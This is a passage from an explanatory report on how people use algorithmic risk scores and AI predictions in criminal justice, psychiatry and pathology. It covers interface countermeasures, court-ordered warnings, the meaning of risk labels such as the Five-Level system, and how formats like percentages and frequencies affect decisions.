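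Participants in the general-knowledge experiment, however, were not asked for a first answer. This suggests a simpler design, in which the display shows the facts of the case first and the score below them or on the next screen. Decision-makers don't have to write down an answer before seeing the score, so they have no earlier answer to defend. It is unclear whether this would work with a useful score, because people may have good reason to let such a score guide their reading of the file.

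Asking for a judgement first takes time. The judge-first group took 14.9 minutes on average to complete the 40 assessments and the others took 11.4 minutes, a difference of about 8 seconds for each of the 25 cases that people judged twice. But half of the assessments in the study took 10 seconds or less. Forming a provisional view of a real file would take a judge or doctor much longer, though this would not be extra time if they would have formed one anyway.

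Judging first may make people more aware of the tool's influence. Participants who judged first said they had revised 59% of their risk estimates because of the tool, compared with 36% among those who saw its percentage from the start. Judging first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the score. An agency that keeps both the first and final estimates can work out how much weight its staff give the score and later check whether their changes were improvements.

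### Taking more time

Rastogi and colleagues ran the student-grade experiments that Collins criticised for misleading participants about the AI's accuracy. They started from the insufficient-adjustment account described earlier. That account's prediction about time later failed in the studies by Röseler and colleagues, but more time could still help simply because it lets people check the model's answer against the facts.

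In the first experiment, 47 workers practised on 15 students and then had to spend exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds on each new student, with the AI's prediction on the screen. They rejected the AI's eight reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had.

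A good countermeasure should produce that pattern, but the pattern rests on little data. Each worker saw two reversed predictions at each time limit, so the 48% and the 67% are each based on 94 judgements. The fitted increase was 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Collins points out that this barely reaches statistical significance, that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and that other ways of testing for an effect of time might have given a different result. He also finds the 10% figure unbelievably low and suspects an error. His suspicion is reasonable, because in the second experiment people who could not see the AI's predictions gave a different answer from the AI in almost 38% of cases.

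The second experiment had 479 participants and used the weaker AI, which was right about 60% of the time. To test a way of rationing time, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence in its prediction was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One group also saw whether the confidence was "low" or "high". The table shows how often each group was right over all 40 students, and over the students for whom the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low.

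| Group | Seconds per student | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every student | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| More time when the AI was unsure, with its confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 43.8% | 61.9% |

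Extra time alone made almost no difference to people's accuracy on students for whom the AI's prediction was unsure and wrong. People with 25 seconds and no label were right on 37.5% of these students, against 36.4% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every student. Adding the label raised the figure to 43.8%, still far below the 61.8% accuracy of people who worked without the AI. The label alone may have caused this gain, or it may have helped only because people also had time to act on it. The experiment could not show which, because it had no group with the label and the same time for every student.

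The time limits also had a side effect. When the AI was confident, people who had only 10 seconds and no label agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% of people who had 17.5 seconds for every student. Having less time should have made them agree more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had grown to distrust the AI because they got more time to think only when its predictions were poor. A display that slows people down on only some cases should probably show them the reason.

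Overall accuracy was practically the same in every group. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so following or ignoring it made little difference on average. An experiment like this can't show how much a delay would raise or lower accuracy with a much better model.

Time pressure had a clearer effect on professionals. Rosbach and colleagues had their 28 pathology staff estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with a 10-second countdown on half of them. The table shows how much weight the final answer gave to the person's own earlier estimate and to the AI's number, followed by the average error in percentage points.

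| | Own estimate | AI's number | Error without AI | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| 10-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The countdown increased the AI's weight, but much of that increase may have been sensible, because hurrying makes people's own estimates worse without affecting the AI's. A rise in average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points means the variance of people's errors grew by roughly 27%. If equal weights were right without a countdown, the weighting formula given earlier implies that hurried people should give the AI a weight of about 0.56, a rise of 0.06, which is close to the observed rise of 0.07. Part of the observed rise may not be a change in behaviour, because a hurried first estimate is a noisier guide to what the same person will think two weeks later, and this alone would lower the first estimate's weight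 in the calculation.

People abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown. In 19 of 280 judgements in each condition, someone moved from the right side of the 25% threshold for a DNA test to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

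More experienced staff relied on the AI less. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its number, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. This isn't necessarily an advantage, because the AI reduced errors on average. The countdown was artificial. Pathologists normally feel time pressure because many specimens are waiting, and they can choose which ones to examine carefully.

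An interface can also make people think before the answer appears, by asking for a first judgement or imposing a pause. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. Rastogi and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Park and others that made people deliberate for longer before they saw the AI's prediction. In Rastogi and colleagues' own experiments, the prediction was on the screen from the start, so people could spend the extra seconds finding reasons to agree with it. They also cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. By the formula at the start of this section, an agency also needs to know whether people still follow the AI when it is right.

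Extra work should not fall only on people who disagree with the model. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas figures, it did, because participants had to correct every error they flagged, and they accepted more wrong figures as a result. Requiring a first judgement or a pause gives everyone the same work. This is fairer to people who disagree, but it takes time in the many cases where the person and the model would have agreed anyway.

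### Written warnings

A written warning is easy to add and leaves the score on the screen, which may be why courts like it. The best-known example comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included a COMPAS chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, all showing a high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment.

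Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, partly because Northpointe keeps its method secret and he could not check it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set limits on the use of the scores. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment must caution the judge that:

- Northpointe has treated COMPAS as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
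- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- agencies must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.

The justices also cautioned judges that, because the scores are based on group data, they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

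The cautions were meant to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but they provide very little guidance. Only the caution about minority offenders suggests which way to adjust, and none indicates how far. Rearrest rates for each score, like those Lansing published for New York, would have been more useful, but Wisconsin had no such study.

The Loomis case gives some reason to doubt that judges act on cautions. Loomis's presentence report already contained a caution against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence, and the judge mentioned them when refusing probation. He later explained that they had only corroborated his other findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. Nobody can check that, and a single case can't establish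 whether the caution had any effect.

Before the experiment with altered scores, Vaccaro ran one that tested a warning. The participants were 225 lay people, 75 in each of three groups, who judged the same 40 Florida defendants. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the genuine COMPAS scores, and the third saw the profiles and scores with a sentence based on the Wisconsin caution about minority offenders. The groups correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend in 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of cases, respectively. Neither the scores nor the warning made a significant difference to accuracy. COMPAS alone was right in 65.0% of cases. When Vaccaro asked participants how they had used the scores, none mentioned the warning.

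The warning could still have had a modest benefit, because the 2.5-point difference between the groups with and without it had a p-value of 0.149, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +6 points. Overall accuracy is also a poor test of a warning about race, because participants could have lowered their ratings of Black defendants, as the warning seems to encourage, and been right about as often as before.

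Genuine scores did not improve accuracy, even though altered scores moved people's ratings by two points out of ten in the other experiment. This may be because Vaccaro calculated accuracy from yes-or-no predictions. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants often moved their estimates towards the tool without changing their yes-or-no predictions.

Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises a larger test of the Wisconsin warnings by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide on bail in 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not whom they would release. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

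Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective. They rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the tool's predictions were not very accurate, but the results were essentially the same. They dropped the step in which people decided before seeing the prediction, and the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions. Using more cases of violent crime did not help either. When they gave participants feedback and paid them for correct answers, they found a small effect that was only weakly significant.

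The effect became clear only when the feedback and payment were combined with strong graphical warnings. People then followed the advice less, but they did so where it was closer to the truth, so the warnings did harm. A general warning gives people a reason to distrust the tool without helping them tell its good advice from its bad. A flag that appears only on unusual cases could help them do this, if the model is wrong more often on those cases.

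## What people take low, moderate and high risk to mean

Many displays show a label instead of a number, so readers have to guess how likely the outcome is. They can guess wrong because developers set the cut-off for "high risk" at different levels, because readers attach different probabilities to the same word, or because labels often leave out what might happen and by when. These problems need different remedies. If every developer used the same cut-offs, one judge could still take "moderate" to mean 10% and another 60%. Printing the percentage would fix that, but a judge could still mistake a 20% risk of any arrest for a 20% risk of violence.

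### Cut-offs that differ between tools

The person in the earlier example has a 20% risk of a new arrest within two years. The agency could give that risk almost any label, depending on whose cut-offs it borrows.

One set of cut-offs, given in *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China*, comes from FoVOx (the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford tool), which estimates the chance that a psychiatric patient will violently reoffend within two years. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on inconsistency in criminal-justice tools, gives the example of a developer who reserves "high risk" for probabilities of 50% and above. The Five-Level system, described below, is an attempt to give all such tools the same labels. These tools predict different outcomes, so the table compares only their cut-offs.

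| Cut-offs | Rule | Label at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The top three tenths of the comparison group are high | High |
| FoVOx | Under 5% is low, 5 to 20% medium, over 20% high | Medium, at the border with high |
| Five-Level system | 5 to 29% is Level II | Below average |
| The developer in *Forks Over Knives* | 50% and above is high | Not high |

Some cut-offs aren't tied to any stated probability. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a score for the risk that a student was wrongly given a college grant. The formula adds two factors, based on the student's age and distance from their parents, and multiplies the sum by a factor for the type of education. Scores from 60 to 79 are "high risk" and scores from 80 to 180 are "very high risk". A student whose two factors add up to 70 is "high risk" on a higher professional course, where the multiplier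 is 1.0, but "very high risk" on a lower vocational course, where the multiplier is 1.2 and the score is 84. An official can't tell from either label how many such students had received the grant improperly.

Different tools can also give the same person different labels. *Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) describes a study at a forensic psychiatric facility in which pairs of tools put people in the same category between 23.2% and 71.4% of the time. Different cut-offs can't be the only cause, because tools can also rank people in different orders. In another study the paper describes, researchers used percentiles to rank 468 people with a history of sexual offending on five tools, and fewer than 5% ranked consistently high or consistently low on all five.

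### Readers who give one word different probabilities

In a questionnaire study by Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" meant. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) measured how much such interpretations differed among 309 people who worked in juvenile courts in 26 American states. Each had dealt with at least 20 cases. About 79% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates.

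All participants read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, on a charge of simple assault. The researchers varied only his race (Black or white) and his risk level (low, moderate, high or very high), and each participant saw one version. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime in the following year. Later they estimated the chances for young people in general at each of the four risk levels, for any crime and for violent crime.

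| Label | Michael, average | Michael, range | Any crime, youths in general | Violent crime, youths in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0 to 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5 to 80% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 0 to 81% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 53 or 55% | 30 to 91% | 73% | 57% |

The paper gives two different averages for "very high", and the upper limits of its ranges for "moderate" and "high" are a few points higher in the text than in the chart. Neither discrepancy matters much here.

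The 309 officials' average estimates rise in the right order, but their individual estimates overlap, which matters because a young person appears before one judge. Some readers of "low" thought Michael about as likely to reoffend as the average reader of "high" did. The standard deviations were 18 points for "moderate" and 20 for "high". If the estimates were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen reader of "moderate" would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen reader of "high" about 30% of the time.

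When people saw a single label, estimates for "very high" were barely above those for "high", but when the same people rated all four labels, the gap was 13 points. Seeing the labels together probably encouraged them to spread their answers out. Hilton and her co-authors similarly found that clinicians' non-numerical ratings of one group of violent offenders shifted when the clinicians compared that group with another. Michael's clean record may also have lowered the estimates for the top two labels, although it made no difference for the lower ones.

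McPhee and colleagues then told participants that Michael, now on probation, had tested positive for marijuana. Participants said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend doing so. The risk label had no detectable direct effect on their answers. With "high" and "very high" merged, each step up the scale changed the stated likelihood by −1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to 2.3).

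The participants' own estimates of risk did predict their answers. Each step up in the label raised the estimated risk by 18.5 points, and each extra point of estimated risk went with a 0.19-point rise in the likelihood of placement. The label therefore had an indirect effect of about 3.5 points per step (18.5 × 0.19). Two officials who both see "high", but take it to mean 31% and 71%, would differ by nearly 8 points in how likely they were to place him, when the average likelihood was only 10.5%.

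That calculation assumes the estimates affected the officials' choices, which is not certain. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign the estimates, and an official who is generally more worried about teenagers might both expect more crime and favour placement. The label also could do little to change decisions, because the researchers chose a violation for which most participants preferred treatment, a warning or more testing, whatever Michael's risk level.

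McPhee and colleagues excluded another 221 people, about two-fifths of those who took part, for failing at least one question about Michael's age, race, gender or risk level. Of these, 123 got his risk level wrong or skipped the question. People who had read "very high" were especially likely to do so. This weakens the comparison between labels, because the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. The exclusions also mean that the results come from the more attentive readers. In a busy court, where nobody checks what a judge remembers, the label may guide decisions even less reliably.

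Clinicians' use of labels suggests the same thing, though it is harder to interpret. In *Integrating static and modifiable risk factors in violence risk assessment*, FoVOx put 30% of 95 patients leaving forensic psychiatric care in its low category, while their clinicians called 67% of them low risk. In *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)*, the tool and the clinicians disagreed on 43 of 84 patients, and the clinicians chose the lower category in 36 of those cases. The clinicians may have estimated a lower risk than the tool did, or they may have agreed that a patient had a 10% risk but considered that low, although FoVOx's medium category starts at 5%. Asking each clinician for a percentage as well as a label would distinguish between these explanations.

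### Labels that leave out the outcome or the period

Readers who don't know what a label refers to may apply it to any outcome. McPhee and colleagues also asked how likely Michael was to violate his probation, and the average estimates for the four labels were 17%, 36%, 49% and 49%, nearly the same as for a new crime. One would expect violations to be more common, because missing a day of school or an appointment can count as one. The participants seem to have read the label as a general measure of how likely Michael was to get into trouble.

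They also expected much of that trouble to be violent. Their estimates for violent crime were 62% to 77% of their estimates for any crime, depending on the label. In the United States, violent offences make up less than a third of youth arrests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a young person arrested several times has several chances of an arrest for violence, but the gap is wide. Nobody has published reoffending rates for each category of the juvenile tools, so we can't say exactly how wrong the estimates were.

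Some officials may not know that these rates are missing. Thirty-three participants said the reports in their jurisdiction gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools have no such figures. McPhee and colleagues suspect these participants mistook a percentile for a probability, the same error as reading a COMPAS score of 9 as a 90% risk.

The highest category of a single tool can mean quite different things depending on the outcome. The University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* examined 10,872 felony cases. In the highest category for missing court, 51.5% of defendants missed a hearing, while in the highest category for new crime, about 40% had a new case. A report that calls a defendant "highest risk" without naming the outcome could refer to either category.

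The length of the period matters just as much. Suppose 10% of a group are arrested within six months, and 10% of those remaining are arrested in each six months after that. After two years, 34% will have been arrested (1 − 0.9⁴). Two readers who agree on these figures could still differ on whether the group is low or moderate risk, because they have different periods in mind.

A display can include both the outcome and the period without much extra space. In the child-protection experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), workers saw a risk score for each child in a referral, with the highest score emphasised. A chart below the scores reminded them how often children at each score were removed from home within two years. But removal is the agency's own decision, so a worker who reads the chart as the chance that a child will be harmed is still making a mistake.

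### How often the label comes true

The PSA's violence flag is the best-documented example of a label whose meaning varies by place. The Champion gives a range of 8.6 to 11% for violent rearrests among flagged people, taking the lower figure from an early Kentucky report and the higher one from a New Jersey manual. Later figures vary more. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, about 1% of flagged people released in Cook County, Illinois, between October 2017 and December 2018 were charged with a new violent crime. A 2018 study of more than 160,000 released defendants in Kentucky found 3%. In New Jersey, 14% of those in the highest risk category had a new arrest for violence.

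Part of the variation may come from whom judges release, because the rates leave out everyone who stayed in jail. More than half of Cook County's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail, while New Jersey, which had the highest of these rates, released 96% of all defendants. But release policy can't explain all of the variation, because Kentucky had a higher rate than Cook County even though it released only 69% of defendants and Cook County released 84%.

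The flag is more consistent as a measure of relative risk. Flagged people had about twice the rate of unflagged people in Cook County and about three times the rate of unflagged people in McLean County, Illinois. In Kentucky, they had about three times the overall rate. A judge could therefore reasonably read the flag as "two or three times as likely as usual", but would need the local base rate to turn that into a probability. Kentucky's court system wrongly told staff in its training materials that flagged people were 17 times as likely to commit violence, and withdrew the figure when The Appeal asked about it.

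The ordinary reading of "high" risk may be nearly right for general reoffending. Officials in McPhee's study took it to mean 51% on average, and 53.8% of the people COMPAS labelled high risk in New York were arrested again within two years. The same reading of the violence flag would be several times too high in New Jersey and about fifty times too high in Cook County.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, explains why a flag for a rare event is usually wrong. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a flag separates people who will have the outcome from people who won't:

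Likelihood ratio = share flagged among those who have the outcome ÷ share flagged among those who do not

Multiplying the base-rate odds by a tool's likelihood ratio gives the odds for a flagged person. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 defendants (3%) will be arrested for violence if released. If a tool flags 12 of those 30 (40%) and 97 of the other 970 (10%), its likelihood ratio is 40% ÷ 10%, or 4. Of the 109 people flagged, 12 (11%) will be arrested for violence if released.

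Published evaluations suggest that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6, according to Pollanen. The figures above for Kentucky and McLean County imply a ratio of about 3. At a 3% base rate, a tool would need a ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be right. Recalibrating the scores would not help, because it can correct the stated percentages but doesn't change how people are ranked by risk. A cut-off at the same point in the ranking would flag the same people.

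Pollanen bases the 50% benchmark on an analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not", and it may be too strict for some decisions. A flag that is right 11% of the time still picks out people at nearly four times the average risk, which could justify a phone call or a reminder but is much weaker support for jail.

Pollanen also shows that a risk label can be less reliable for some groups than for others. In heavily policed areas, people who will never be violent still accumulate arrests and convictions, so a tool that counts these will wrongly flag more of them. In a simplified model, the flag is therefore correct less often for such a group, even if the group is no more violent than the rest of the population. A judge who sees only the flag can't correct for this difference.

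In psychiatric tools, too, "high risk" can correspond to different rates of violence. Across 57 samples of people assessed with eight common tools for violence risk, the median rate of violence among those labelled high risk was 12.9% a year. In a quarter of the samples the rate was below 6.5%, and in another quarter it was above 19%. The rate tended to be higher in samples where people without the label were also more violent, so the label's meaning again depends in large part on the base rate.

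### What a cut-off hides

Even a reader who knows the rate for each label loses information when the display replaces a score with a category. In the earlier example of ten equal groups, the COMPAS cut-offs label the 10% group "medium" and the 13% group "high", although only 3 percentage points separate them. The person at 20% gets the same "high" label as people at 13% and 33%.

This can change who gets help. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 100 in each group, and the agency has 100 places on a support programme. An officer who can see the scores gives every place to the top group, which includes 33 people who would otherwise be arrested. An officer who sees only "high risk" has 300 people to choose from and no way to rank them. If that officer chooses at random, the programme reaches 22 people who would otherwise be arrested, a third fewer.

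A category can also hide uncertainty in the score. In the FoVOx feasibility study of 84 patients, the tool gave a range of scores instead of a single score for the 15 patients with missing information. Four of these ranges spanned two categories, and the researchers gave the clinicians the higher one. That may be a cautious choice, but a clinician who saw only "high" would not have known that the patient might equally have been "medium".

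### The argument over categories

In *The case against categorical risk estimates*, Scurich (2018) argues on both empirical and principled grounds that experts should stop using labels such as "low", "moderate" and "high" risk. The evidence is that people disagree about what level of risk each category stands for, and that dividing a continuous estimate into categories does not make it predict better. The second finding is almost guaranteed, because a category calculated from a score can't contain information that the score lacks. The case for categories therefore has to rest on how people use them.

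On principle, *The case against categorical risk estimates* objects that a cut-off is a value judgement presented as a scientific finding. Someone has to decide how bad it is to restrict a person who would have done no harm, compared with leaving free a person who then does. If a decision-maker wants to keep the total harm as small as possible, the cut-off for acting should be

cost of a needless restriction ÷ (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a missed case)

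If a missed case and a needless restriction are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed case is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. An agency that restricts everyone above 20% is acting as though one missed case were as bad as four needless restrictions. A judge might reject that ratio, but would not learn of it from a display that shows only "high risk". Scurich considers the choice of ratio a matter for the court, not the expert.

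The main argument for categories is that people want them. Scurich acknowledges that judges and practitioners prefer them, and two of the most widely used forensic tools, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require them. But this preference is weak evidence that people understand the categories, since McPhee's officials might have been comfortable with labels that they each interpreted very differently.

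A better argument for categories, which *Forks Over Knives* reports, is that they could make judges more consistent, because judges might also interpret raw probabilities differently. One judge may find a 20% risk alarming and another may find it small. This is plausible, but a label can produce consistency only if it comes with an agreed response. Otherwise, judges can differ over what the label means and what to do about it. Hilton and her co-authors found that adding a verbal label to a numerical probability had no effect on clinicians' hypothetical decisions. The study included only 60 clinicians and could have missed a modest effect, but it gives no reason to think that readers who have the number also need the label.

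Categories can also help divide limited resources, but the cut-offs have to suit the population. *Forks Over Knives* points out that a tool for allocating probation supervision is useless if it calls 90% of people high risk. If the outcome is rare, cut-offs based on rank will always put someone in the top category, even when that person will most likely do no harm.

### Tying each label to a stated rate

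The Five-Level system is the most ambitious attempt to keep risk categories and give them a fixed meaning. Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues proposed it in *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System* (2017) for the Council of State Governments Justice Center, an American organisation, and its partners. Each level has a range of two-year reoffending rates and a description of the person's *criminogenic needs*, which are problems linked to reoffending, such as substance abuse. The State of Minnesota's *Evidence-Based 5-Level Framework for Probation Supervision* (2026) includes a supervision table with the minimum monitoring for each level.

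| Level | Reoffending within two years, without intervention | Stated average | Monitoring in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | 3% | Minimal, may be automated |
| II | 5 to 29% | 19% | Quarterly |
| III | 30 to 49% | 40% | Monthly |
| IV | 50 to 84% | 65% | Twice monthly |
| V | 85% or more | 90% | Weekly |

An officer with this table no longer has to guess what a level means. The cut-offs still create sharp steps, since someone at 29% has quarterly checks and someone at 30% has monthly ones. The stated averages can also mislead. In the ten-group example, Level II would contain the groups at 6, 8, 10, 13 and 20%, whose average is 11.4% rather than the stated 19%, so an agency would need to print its own averages.

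Real tools have proved difficult to fit to the levels because reoffending rates depend on the people assessed. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) describes a sample of probationers with too few high-risk people to fill Level V, and a prison sample unsuitable for filling Level I. Sexual reoffending is rarer than reoffending in general, so the developers of two tools for predicting it, the Static-99R and the VRS-SO, dropped Level V and split Level IV in two. They also defined Level III as roughly the middle half of their samples, not as a rate of 30 to 49%. Level III on these tools is therefore a rank, and a reader who knows the general table would badly overestimate the risk of a man placed there.

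Hogan and Olver compared the levels that two tools gave to the same people, using the records of 1,404 men in treatment programmes in Canadian and New Zealand prisons. The tools were the Static-99R, which relies mainly on criminal history, and the part of the VRS-SO that measures treatment needs. The levels matched in 35.2% of cases and were at least two levels apart in 18.4%. About 26% would have matched by chance.

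This was a severe test, and it doesn't refute the idea of stating a rate for each level, because two tools that use different information can both be calibrated and still put the same man at different levels. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that a level describes what a person is like. Men at Level III on the Static-99R had anywhere from about one treatment need to all 17 that the VRS-SO covers, and men at Level I had only slightly fewer needs on average than men at Level III. An officer who assigned treatment from the level alone would often choose the wrong amount.

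Blais and colleagues, who include one of the system's designers, reported better results with a tool that predicts general reoffending among people with a history of sexual offending. They used records of 2,390 people to set the levels and records of 1,081 to check the descriptions. The tool's scores fitted four of the five levels reasonably well, and nobody was in Level V. People in Levels II to IV mostly matched their descriptions, but people in Level I again had more needs than expected. Blais and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ratings from two closely related tools agreed more often under the system than under the tools' original categories.

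Even in this more successful case, the levels did not keep their original rates. Blais and colleagues centered the average level on the score that matched the two-year reoffending rate of men under supervision in Ontario, 21.6%. In the original system, that rate belongs in Level II. The person at 20% is therefore below average by Minnesota's table but close to the middle of "average" by this tool's version of the same system.

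Changing the labels can also change what happens to people whose risk has not changed. Hogan and Olver describe an outpatient programme for sexual violence where probation officers used assessments to decide on mandatory treatment and closer supervision. Under the new system, 45% of the people assessed moved from the lowest of the old categories to Level III, although their scores were the same as before. An officer who had the reoffending rate for each score would have seen that these people's risk was also the same.

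## The same risk shown as a percentage, a frequency, a phrase, a graph or a range

An agency that replaces a risk category with a number still has to choose how to write the number. For the person with a 20% risk of a new arrest within two years, it could show "20%", "20 in 100", "1 in 5", "80% likely to remain arrest-free", a phrase, a chart or a range. Most experiments on these choices have tested lay people reading about health. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles from this research published up to 2020. Far fewer studies have tested judges, lawyers or clinicians.

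### Percentages and frequencies

The best-known evidence that "20%" and "20 in 100" have different effects comes from forensic psychiatry. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) surveyed members of a professional association. The 409 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who replied read summaries of real patients and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They considered a patient much more dangerous when the risk was given as a frequency than when the same risk was given as a probability. In one comparison, 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those told that similar patients had a 20% chance of violence.

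Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind than percentages do. Readers may picture twenty violent people when they see "20 out of 100 patients", but "20%" doesn't mention any people for them to picture.

Format also affected clinicians' own estimates, which were lower on a frequency scale than on a probability scale. But at any given estimate, clinicians rated the patient as a higher risk if they had used the frequency scale. These effects oppose each other when clinicians make the estimate, but only the second applies when a model makes it. Switching a model's display to frequencies should therefore make clinicians more cautious.

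Later studies of professionals found a weaker effect or none. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up with 226 clinical psychologists, tested whether a vivid description of the violence would have the same influence as a frequency, as it should if mental images cause the effect. Both made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. These psychologists may find violence easier to picture, but a difference found in only one subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. In *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, 403 judges ruled on whether to commit someone to hospital, and their rulings were no stricter after a frequency than after a probability or a risk category. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, also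 found no difference in the recommendations of 246 people who work in pretrial courts when risk was shown as a probability rather than a frequency.

Percentages and frequencies seem to be interchangeable for lay readers. Ancker and colleagues found six comparisons of how large a risk seemed in each format, and five showed no difference. The sixth compared frequencies in a paragraph with percentages in a table, so the layout could explain its result. In 2013, Trevena and colleagues cited some evidence that frequencies make risks seem larger, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. Ancker and colleagues' newer review gives little support for that as a general rule.

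In 16 of 22 findings, risks written in the form "1 in 5" seemed larger or more worrying than the same risks written as percentages or as rates out of 100 or 1,000. Risks in this form are also awkward to compare, because 1 in 8 is a smaller risk than 1 in 5 although 8 is the larger number. Benda (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reports strong evidence that people calculate differences between risks more easily from rates with a fixed denominator.

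Guidance often recommends frequencies because they are easier to understand. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), a review for clinicians who treat people at risk of broken bones, describes "X out of 100 people like you" as consistently easier than a percentage. Part of the support it cites comes from a different task, in which people must combine several probabilities. In an example from Trevena and colleagues, 0.3% of people have bowel cancer, a test detects half of the cancers, and 3% of healthy people also test positive. Few readers can work out from these figures how likely someone with a positive test is to have cancer. The calculation is much easier if they read that, of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer and 15 of those test positive, while about 300 of the other 9,970 also test positive. The answer is 15 out of 315, or 4.8%.

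Counts of this kind, all taken from one group of people, are called *natural frequencies*, and they help people combine probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), medical students solved 7% of such problems when they had probabilities and 45% when they had natural frequencies. But a reader who sees a model's finished estimate has no probabilities to combine. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), Ancker, Benda and colleagues found conflicting results on whether people identify or remember a single risk better as a percentage or as a rate. The stronger reason to write "20 in 100 people with this score" is that it names the group, but "20% of people with this score" does that equally well.

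Decimal places probably do more harm than the choice between these formats. In one large study, extra decimal places made a cancer risk seem larger and made it harder to remember. People also had less trust in percentages with two or more decimal places than in those with one or none.

### Stating the risk or its opposite

*The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011) found that participants who read that a person was "26% likely to be violent" were more likely to commit that person to hospital than those who read "74% likely to be nonviolent". The two percentages describe the same risk, so anyone who applies a fixed cut-off should make the same decision after reading either.

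This could happen because people dwell on whichever outcome the sentence mentions. They might also take the wording as a hint. An expert who chooses to mention nonviolence may seem to favour release, and a reader who trusts the expert would have some reason to consider that. A computer display that uses the same wording for everyone gives no such hint about a particular person, but the reader may not know that the wording is fixed.

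In health research, framing most consistently affects how likely good outcomes seem. All 11 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected showed that a benefit seemed more likely when the text gave the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. For bad outcomes, such as side effects, only four of eight findings showed that stating the chance of harm made it seem more likely. The evidence on intentions was more consistent. People were less willing to choose a treatment if they read how many patients it harmed than how many it spared.

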